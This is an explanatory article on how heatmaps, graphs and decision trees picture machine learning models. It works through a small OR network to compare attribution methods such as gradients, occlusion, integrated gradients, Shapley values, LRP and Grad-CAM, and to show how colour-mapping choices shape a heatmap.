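# Heatmaps, graphs and decision trees as explanations of machine learning models

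## What heatmaps, graphs and trees show about a model

Heatmaps, node-link graphs and tree diagrams are three common ways of picturing a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers computed from data. A heatmap is a grid or image in which colours represent numbers. A node-link graph shows things as dots or boxes and the connections between them as lines. A tree diagram is a graph that starts from a single box, the root, and splits into branches that never rejoin, so exactly one path leads from the root to each endpoint, or leaf.

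People draw such pictures because they learn very little from the numbers alone. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) gives three reasons for wanting to understand a model: to learn something about the data, to judge whether a model that makes important decisions about people deserves trust, and to find where a model goes wrong. It adds that many models don't need to be interpreted, such as those that play chess or, more debatably, recognize faces.

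*Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2023) catalogues 542 visualisation techniques, up from 200 in an earlier survey, *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020). Heatmaps appear in 149 of the 542 and node-link diagrams in 128. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews 259 papers from much the same field.

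### Models, parameters and predictions

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It has records of past patients, each with a set of input variables, such as age and blood pressure. (Much of the literature calls these "features".) An algorithm produces a model from these records. The earlier survey by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues uses "algorithm" for the method and "model" for the result of training. Given a new patient's input variables, the model returns an output, the prediction.

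If the model is a decision tree, each box above the leaves holds a test such as "age over 65", and each leaf holds a prediction. The 65 is a parameter, a number set during training. A short decision tree is an interpretable model, which means it is small and simple enough that a person can read its structure as the explanation.

A neural network is made up of units, also called neurons. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) describes how a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The weights are parameters, and so is the bias, a constant that most units add to the sum. Units that have the same inputs and pass their activations to the same places form a layer, and a deep network has many layers between input and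 output.

A common choice for the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

All of this fits into a network small enough to work through by hand. Call it the OR network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − h2

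With zeros and ones as inputs, there are only four cases.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 when x1 or x2 or both are 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation OR. Without the ReLUs, the output would be (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 for all inputs.

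The network also accepts fractions. The output rises as the sum of the inputs rises from 0 to 1, and stays flat beyond 1 because an equal increase in h2 cancels every further increase in h1. This plateau causes problems for some methods of computing heatmaps. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) demonstrates them with a similar toy network, whose output also goes flat once the sum of its two inputs passes 1.

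### Structure, parameters and analysis results

A picture of a model can show its structure, its parameters or the result of an analysis, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

A model's structure is which of its parts connect to which. In the OR network, both inputs feed both hidden units, and both hidden units feed the output, which makes six connections. The parameters are the nine numbers attached to this structure: six weights and three biases (two of them zero). An analysis result is what a person computes from the finished model. One example is an attribution, which is a number for how much one input variable or internal unit contributed to an output under a stated rule.

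Two networks that compute different functions can have the same diagram if it shows only units and connections, without the weights. Kang's lecture slides on feedforward networks give an example, a network for exclusive or, the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has the same hidden units as the OR network, but its output weights are 1 and −2 instead of 1 and −1. When both inputs are 1, it outputs 2 − 2 = 0, while the OR network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. The two networks agree on the other three possible inputs.

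Activations exist only when someone runs the model on a particular input, so they are not part of its structure or parameters. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) therefore lists them as a separate thing to visualize. Recording activations is one of the simplest ways to analyze a model.

Each of the three displays can carry each kind of content:

| Display | Structure | Parameters | Analysis result |
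|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A grid with a filled cell wherever two units connect | A grid of weights, with colour for size and sign | A saliency heatmap: colour over a photograph, by each pixel's attribution |
| Graph | Boxes for layers, lines for the data that passes between them | Dots for units, lines for weights, with thickness for size | An attribution graph: active patterns inside a network and their contributions to one another on one prompt |
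| Tree | The order of the tests in a decision tree | The thresholds in the tests and the predictions in the leaves | A surrogate: a small tree that imitates a deep network |

How much training determines depends on the model. For most neural networks, an engineer chooses the structure and training sets the weights. Training a decision tree also determines its structure, since the algorithm picks which variable to test at each box as well as the threshold.

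Drawings of a model's structure also vary in detail. La Rosa and colleagues separate the computational graph, which includes every operation, from the architecture graph, which has one box per layer. Popular programs differ in the same way. *iNNspector* (2024), a paper on a tool for debugging networks, describes TensorBoard as drawing a model down to single operations and Netron as drawing it more abstractly, by layers. The same network can therefore look very different in the two programs, even though both drawings are correct.

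Heatmaps carry the opposite risk, because ones with quite different content look alike. A red square may stand for a connection, a large weight or a high attribution. The most familiar kind is the saliency heatmap, which *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes as often a transparent layer of colour over the original image. For the OR network, a saliency heatmap would have two squares, one for each input. Suppose the input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and a variable's attribution is how far the output falls when that variable is set to 0. Setting x1 to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so x1 gets an attribution of 1. x2 is already 0, so its attribution is 0. The heatmap has one dark square and one blank one, and neither colour represents a parameter of the network. A different attribution rule could have produced different colours from the same nine parameters.

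### The whole model, its behaviour, and single predictions

Krause and colleagues distinguish two ways of presenting a model. In the white-box approach, which they illustrate with decision trees, one draws the structure that training built. In the black-box approach, one charts how outputs vary with inputs, without looking inside the model. The three formulas of the OR network are a complete white-box description. The truth table without its two middle columns is a black-box description, and it would also fit any network that computes OR in a different way.

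Black-box pictures can still be very informative. One technique that Krause and colleagues use is partial dependence. To see how a model responds to one variable f, they set f to a chosen value v in every row of the data, leave everything else as it was, and average the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ prediction(row i, with f set to v)

Here N is the number of rows. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. In one example, a model predicted a patient's risk of disease, and the researchers expected risk to rise with blood glucose. The curve instead dipped right at the average glucose level, which exposed a flaw in the data without anyone having to inspect the model's internals. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and data preparation had filled each gap with the average, so an average value often meant that glucose had not been measured.

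The method also works on the OR network, with the four rows of the truth table as the data. If x1 is set to 0 in every row, the outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If x1 is set to 1 in every row, the outputs are all 1. So switching x1 on raises the output by 0.5 on average.

That 0.5 describes the model overall but no single case. Switching x1 on raises the output by 1 when x2 is 0 and changes nothing when x2 is 1. La Rosa and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns the model's decision on one input, and global if it describes behaviour over a wider range of inputs, often a whole dataset. Saliency heatmaps are normally local, and *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) lists as one of their limits that they explain only individual examples. A reader who concludes from one heatmap that it shows what the model relies on in general has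 made a global claim from local evidence. Global explanations can be misapplied to single cases too, since a rejected loan applicant learns little about her own case from a chart of what matters on average.

### Faithfulness and fidelity

An explanation can look sensible and be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the heatmap colours the dog, most people will find the heatmap convincing, but the network may have relied on the lawn. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that people could judge a heatmap's usefulness subjectively but lacked an objective measure of its quality. They proposed one, and many others have followed. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* warns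 that some attribution techniques mislead because their calculations are too weakly tied to the network's output.

Fidelity is narrower and easier to measure. It applies to surrogates, which are simpler models that people train to imitate another model and show in its place. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original model.

A tree that imitates the OR network shows the difference. Its root tests whether x1 is above 0.5, and if it is, the tree predicts 1. Otherwise, a second box tests whether x2 is above 0.5, and the tree predicts 1 if so and 0 if not. The tree and the network agree on all four inputs of the truth table, so fidelity is 100 per cent.

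If the inputs can also be fractions, and any network output of at least 0.5 counts as a 1, the network and the tree no longer always agree. For x1 = x2 = 0.4, the network's output is 0.8, which counts as a 1, while the tree gives 0. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on an eighth of them, and fidelity falls to 87.5 per cent. Both models are unchanged and fidelity fell only because they were compared on a different set of inputs, so a fidelity score means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used.

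Even at 100 per cent, the tree would be a poor guide to how the network works. The tree tests x1 first and often doesn't test x2 at all, while the network adds the two together and treats them alike. It would be wrong to infer from the tree that x1 matters more, and a tree with the variables swapped would score just as well.

### The problem of scale

A decision tree with eight leaves has seven tests, so it has fifteen boxes and fits on a page. A reader can follow any patient from the root to a leaf and see every parameter used in the prediction.

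Size alone can take this advantage away. Krause and colleagues ask how anyone would interpret hundreds or thousands of classification rules, despite the reputation of such rules for being highly interpretable. Deep networks are far larger. In 2018, Hohman and colleagues described them as having millions of parameters, and large language models now have billions.

A graph of two fully connected layers with 1,000 units each needs a million lines. Hohman and colleagues use the word "hairball" for graphs in which so many lines cross that no pattern is visible. Heatmaps are more compact, but a billion weights at one pixel each would still fill about 120 high-resolution (4K) screens. Seeing all the weights would not explain much either, because what a weight does depends on the other weights around it.

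Anyone drawing a network has to reduce it first, for example by keeping only the largest weights, averaging over each layer, recording what happens on a single input, or training a surrogate model. Each method discards different information, so the choice of method affects what the reader sees.

The choice matters even in the OR network. Its two output weights are 1 and −1, which average to 0. A picture that coloured each layer by its average weight would leave this layer blank, as if the hidden units had no effect on the output. Averaging the absolute values gives 1, so the layer would show up, but the picture would lose the minus sign, which keeps the output at 1 instead of 3 when both inputs are on.

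## How a saliency heatmap is computed

A saliency heatmap summarizes a deep network's response to a single input as one number for each part of that input. To compute one, a researcher needs a trained network, an input such as a photograph, and one output number to explain. For an image classifier, the output number is usually the score of one class, such as "husky", before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The same photograph can give quite different heatmaps for "husky" and "sofa".

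The rules that most others build on date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still use them. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compares a new method with integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and several versions of Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys more than twenty rules and concludes that all of them depend on assumptions.

For the OR network, the heatmap depends heavily on the rule used to assign credit. The network outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0), the reference input that represents the absence of a signal. Some rules give each of the two input values half the credit for this difference, and others give them none.

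### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + b

The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to any given image it behaves almost like a linear model. The weights of this local approximation are the derivatives of the score, and Simonyan and colleagues used their sizes as attributions:

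attribution of i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the score, xᵢ is one input variable, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. Together these derivatives form the gradient, which backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives in training, computes in one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of its three attributions. The pixels that stand out are those where a tiny change would affect the score most.

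At the input (1, 1), a slight change in x1 or x2 leaves the OR network's output at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the heatmap is blank.

This is an example of saturation, in which an input has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an even simpler example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. They argue that if an input differs from the baseline in one variable and the output also differs, any attribution method should give that variable a non-zero attribution. Gradients fail this test, which they call sensitivity. The problem also arises when the curve is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey use 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034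 at x = 1.

The zeros correctly show that a small change to either input of the OR network at (1, 1) does not affect the output. They mislead only a reader who takes them to show how much each input contributed to the output.

A common variant multiplies each derivative by its input value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is the amount that the variable adds to the score. At (1, 1) the result is still (0, 0), because both derivatives are zero there.

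SmoothGrad, another variant, adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. Sarpong and Commey credit it with removing much of the speckle from image heatmaps. It helps little on a wide plateau, though. If the noise on each input of the OR network has a standard deviation of 0.2, then starting from (1, 1), the two inputs add up to less than 1 in only about one copy in 5,000, and the gradient is zero for all the others. Some implementations average the derivatives with their signs, which gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Others average the absolute values, and the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed network.

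### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of an image with a grey square and watched how the classifier's output changed. Moving the square across the image gives one number per position:

attribution of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

A researcher can use this method to check whether a classifier relies on an object or on its surroundings. It needs no derivatives, so it works on any model you can run. The first heatmap of the OR network, for the input (1, 0), used this method with a patch of one input and a covering value of 0.

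At (1, 1), covering x1 leaves (0, 1), and covering x2 leaves (1, 0). The output is still 1 in both cases because either input alone is enough to produce it, so occlusion gives (0, 0). The gradient is also (0, 0), but because the inputs add up to more than 1. At (0.7, 0.6), the gradient is still (0, 0) for the same reason, but covering x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, and covering x2 lowers it to 0.7, so the occlusion attributions are 0.4 and 0.3.

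A patch that covers both inputs lowers the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0 and gets an attribution of 1. The size of the patch can thus determine whether a heatmap shows anything. If a network recognizes a cat by either ear, a patch may have a large effect when it hides both ears but none when it hides only one.

Occlusion can also be slow, because the network must run again for each position of the patch. Covering a 224 × 224 image one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs. Another problem is that the score may drop simply because the network never saw such an unnatural image in training, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out about a similar test that alters pixels.

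### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but stopped relying on its value at a single point. They draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, compute the gradient all along it, and multiply the average by the distance that each variable travels:

attribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is black, the points along the line are copies of the photograph that range from black to its original brightness. A computer approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300.

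Four points are enough for the OR network:

| α | Point on the line | x1 + x2 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | (0.125, 0.125) | 0.25 | (1, 1) |
| 0.375 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.75 | (1, 1) |
| 0.625 | (0.625, 0.625) | 1.25 | (0, 0) |
| 0.875 | (0.875, 0.875) | 1.75 | (0, 0) |

The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and each input changes by 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). They add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for every input and baseline because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. Attributions computed from gradients alone or by occlusion don't have this property.

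Integrated gradients also have what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built inside. This suits a reader who wants to know how the output depends on the input, but the heatmap can't show which internal mechanism produced that output.

The straight line is not the only possible path. Another runs along the x1 axis from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then up to (1, 1). On this path, the output increases only while x1 changes, so the attributions are (1, 0), which also add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry, meaning that two variables with the same role in the function and the same values should get equal attributions. They claimed that integrated gradients are the only path method that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023),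 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such proofs are useful to someone who already accepts the conditions, but they can't show that a reader of heatmaps should want those conditions to hold.

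### Shapley values

Another way to treat the two inputs alike is to average the attributions from the two paths that change one input at a time. On the path that changes x1 first, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. On the path that changes x2 first, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. The averages, (0.5, 0.5), are the Shapley values.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a heatmap, the players are input variables and the winnings are the output. For d variables, the formula is:

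attribution of i = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of variables in the set. v(S) is the output when only the variables in S are present. In the simplest version, absent variables take their baseline values, and v(S) is measured relative to the output at the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly the members of S come before i. A variable's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds to the output when the variables are added in random order. With two variables, both fractions are ½, and the Shapley value of x1 is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5.

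The formula also shows that occlusion, which removes one variable from the complete input, measures only what that variable contributes when it is added last. In the OR network at (1, 1), occlusion therefore gives both variables 0, even though whichever is added first raises the output by 1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this kind of calculation to explain individual predictions before Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in 2017. Lundberg and Lee also presented a theorem, which Sarpong and Commey restate, about explanations that add up one contribution per variable. For a fixed function v, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, a variable that equals its baseline gets 0, and a variable whose effect is at least as large in a second model, whatever else is present, gets at least as much credit there.

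Computing Shapley values exactly means running the network on every subset of variables, which takes 2^d runs for d variables. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 variables. A photograph of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000, even ignoring colour. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, tests only a sample of subsets. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which variables were present, weighting the subsets so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

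For images, grouping pixels can also reduce the number of players. Common groups are square patches and superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour. Prabhakaran and colleagues use nested shapes that an algorithm finds in the image, and replace the absent ones with mid-grey. They stress that changing the unit changes the explanation itself. In the OR network, for example, x1 and x2 get 0.5 each as separate players, but a single unit containing both gets 1.

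Correlated variables cause a harder problem. For example, a model's output may be just x1, while in the data x2 always equals x1 and zeros and ones are equally common. The input to explain is (1, 1). One method fills in absent variables with values drawn from the data, regardless of the variables that are present, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. The other uses only values that fit the variables that are present. Knowing that x2 is 1 then reveals that x1 is 1, so both get 0.25, although the model never uses x2.

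Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement over this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the first option for almost all purposes, because the second confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the first tests the model on combinations of values that never occur in reality. For a heatmap meant to show what a network computes, Janzing and colleagues have the better case, because it is misleading to give credit to a variable the network doesn't use. However, their option depends on how the network behaves on strange inputs that it wasn't trained to handle.

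### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the unit's sum, so the total stays the same at every layer.

For the OR network at (1, 1), the output of 1 is the sum of 2 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 receives 2 and h2 receives −1. The unit h1 passes 1 to each input. Ignoring h2's bias and splitting its −1 evenly gives each input −0.5 from h2, for a result of (0.5, 0.5). If the bias of −1 is instead treated as a third input, h2 passes −1 to each of the two inputs and +1 to the bias. The result is then (0, 0), with all the credit on the bias.

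LRP is better described as a family of rules than as a single rule. Sundararajan and colleagues say that it lacks implementation invariance, as does DeepLIFT, a related method that measures each unit's change from its activation on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey, however, count the property as holding for the standard LRP rules on certain kinds of network. Anyone who relies on this property should check the particular rule and network.

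### Why the maps differ

The rules don't always disagree. At (0.3, 0.3), most of them match:

| Rule | What it measures | At (0.3, 0.3) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a tiny change in one input, per unit of change | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient × input | The same effect, scaled by the input's size | (0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | The drop in output when one input goes to 0 and the other stays | (0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0) |
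| Integrated gradients | An input's share of the rise when both inputs grow together | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | What an input adds on average, over all orders of arrival | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Between (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), the network is linear, with output x1 + x2. There is only one sensible way to divide the total of a linear function, and the four rules that divide a total all produce it. The division becomes ambiguous when the inputs add up to more than 1 and can replace each other. Removing x1 would then change nothing, but it is also true that x1 contributed half of the output.

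Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x1 is the smaller value, so integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to x1, and the result is (1, 0). For Shapley values, the inputs are switched from baseline one at a time. Switching the first leaves the function at 0 and switching the second raises it to 1, whichever order is used, so averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

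Deep networks have a great many such bends. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the variables in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices:

- what it means for a variable to be absent
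- which baseline to use
- which path to take from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs to test
- what quantity, if any, to pass back through the layers

On their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the network only if the methods share these choices.

The user also chooses which output number to explain. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may help tell two breeds apart but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. Most heatmap methods explain the score of one class and therefore address only "Why husky?". To compare the two breeds, one can apply integrated gradients to the husky score minus the shih-tzu score. Because the method is linear, the result is the husky map minus the shih-tzu map, and whatever supports both breeds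 equally cancels out.

### How the baseline changes a map

Integrated gradients divide up the difference between two outputs, so a different baseline means a different total to divide. For the OR network at (1, 1):

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |

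If the inputs were the brightness of two pixels, a black baseline would colour both pixels on the map, and a mid-grey one would leave the map blank. Changing the baseline can also move credit from one input to another. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies its two inputs. At the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives credits of (0.5, 0.5), but the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1), because x1 already has its final value and only x2 changes.

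Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero. They use a black image for photographs and an embedding vector of zeros for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network). With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is 0 for any black pixel, so integrated gradients assigns no credit to a beetle's black shell, even if the network recognizes the beetle by that shell.

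The baseline can also be the average training image, which for a large photo collection is close to uniform grey, or a blurred copy of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey report that, for the same model and input, switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline can flip the sign of most attributions, so evidence for a class in one map becomes evidence against it in the other.

Another method, called expected gradients, computes the map for many baselines drawn from the training data and averages the results. With the four rows of the truth table as baselines, the OR network at (1, 1) gets (0.125, 0.125). Three of the four rows already produce an output of 1, so only (0, 0) leaves a difference in output to explain. Averaging avoids picking a single arbitrary colour as the baseline, but the map now explains how the input differs from typical data, and it will change if the data change.

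Sarpong and Commey don't consider this dependence a fault, provided that researchers state their baseline and don't present the map as the only correct one. That seems right, but it means a reader can't interpret an integrated-gradients heatmap printed without its baseline.

### Grad-CAM

All the rules so far can assign a number to every pixel. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead takes its numbers from inside a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. A convolutional layer has many small sets of weights and applies each set at every position in the image. Each set produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that shows where a particular pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but still record their location.

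The computation begins with the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation in the layer. Averaging this gradient over the grid gives one weight per channel:

weight of channel k = (1/Z) × Σ over cells c of ∂f/∂A(k, c)

A(k, c) is the activation of channel k in cell c, and Z is the number of cells. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

map at cell c = ReLU( Σ over channels k of weight of k × A(k, c) )

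Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. The grid in their networks had only 14 × 14 cells, so the map is coarse and needs enlarging to fit the photograph. Grad-CAM still separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlighted the cat when they explained the cat score and the dog when they explained the dog score, while two older pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both.

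Averaging the gradients can hide a cell that contributes to the score. For example, a model might have a single channel with two cells, and a score equal to the first activation minus the second. If the activations are (1, 0), the score is 1, and all of it comes from the first cell. But the gradients are (1, −1), which average to 0, so the channel's weight is 0 and the map is blank.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

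map at cell c = Σ over channels k of ∂f/∂A(k, c) × A(k, c)

In the example, this gives (1 × 1, −1 × 0) = (1, 0), which is correct.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM colour cells that should be blank. With activations (1, 1) and gradients (3, −1), the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM colours both cells equally. HiResCAM gives (3, −1), which shows that the second cell lowered the score. Draelos and Carin found this problem in chest scans. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, as if the network had relied on the wrong organs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

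Using everyday photographs of 20 classes of object, Draelos and Carin also measured how far each method's maps were from the locations that the network used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by definition, because they define those locations by the same product that HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that averaging changes the map in trained networks and not only in invented examples. Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps, and for 16 of the 20 classes they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger.

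HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the product of each activation and its gradient equals the amount that activation adds to the score. With several fully connected layers, the score can level off as it does in the OR network, and the heatmap can again omit an activation that matters because its gradient is zero.

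Many popular networks, including standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet, average each channel over the whole grid before their final layer. In these networks, every cell of a channel has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map after rescaling and removing negative values. Draelos and Carin had to modify both networks to see any difference in their experiment on photographs.

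## How the numbers become a coloured picture

An attribution method returns an array of numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, integrated gradients give 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. A program then combines the three numbers for each pixel, clips extreme values, rescales the rest, enlarges the grid if necessary, looks up a colour for each number and lays the result over the photograph. Most of these steps discard information. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) call the mapping from numbers to colours "surprisingly nuanced" and warn that it can greatly change the impression the picture gives.

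### Colour channels and signs

Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue attributions are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. A program can reduce them to one number in several ways:

| Rule | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | Contributions that cancel out |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | The sign and the other two channels |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | All three signs |

The same pixel can therefore come out blank or bright. Summing suits integrated gradients, because the pixel values still add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, suits plain gradients, which are used to find the pixels the score is sensitive to.

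In the OR network at (1, 1), where h1 and h2 contribute 2 and −1, a heatmap of absolute values would show 2 and 1, as if both units raised the output. If the program sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, the heatmap would not show h2 at all.

Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values of the gradient gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They suggest that this is because the gradient's sign depends on whether an object is darker or brighter than its background. Brightening the pixels of a dark ball on a bright background lowers the "ball" score, while brightening those of a bright ball on a dark background raises it. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient does count as evidence for the digit.

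That argument applies to gradients. In integrated gradients and Shapley values, the sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score relative to the baseline, so dropping the sign makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it.

### Clipping and rescaling

A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. If four pixels have attributions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 10, dividing by the maximum gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1, and the first three look equally black. Capping the values at 0.3 before dividing gives 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1. The first three pixels now look different from each other, but the fourth looks the same as the third, even though its attribution is about 33 times as large.

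Smilkov and colleagues cap attributions at the 99th percentile, and report that without a cap a map may be almost entirely black. On a 224 × 224 map, about 500 pixels then share the top colour. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) applies the same cap and also raises everything below the 80th percentile to a common minimum, so only 19 per cent of the pixels keep distinct values. This blanks four fifths of the picture even if the attributions are spread evenly across it, so the background looks clean whatever the network does. It also removes every negative attribution when more than a fifth of the attributions are positive.

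Rescaling usually means dividing each map by its own maximum. If the largest attribution is 0.02 in one map and 2.0 in another, both peaks become 1 and get the same colour, although the second was 100 times as high. Drawing both maps on a shared scale from 0 to 2 restores the difference, but the first map then uses only the lowest 1 per cent of the scale and looks blank. A shared scale is better for comparing the sizes of attributions, and separate scales for comparing their locations.

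Rescaling also affects the heatmaps for the OR network. At (1, 1), integrated gradients gave (0.5, 0.5) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3) with the baseline (0.2, 0.2). Both become (1, 1) after rescaling, so the two heatmaps look the same.

*A Note about* (2018), a short paper on integrated gradients, describes a similar loss in pictures of digits. The rescaled pictures kept the sign of each attribution but not its size. As the researchers replaced more of the network's parameters with random numbers, the total of the attributions approached zero, but the pictures did not show this change. Printing the total next to each picture would have shown it.

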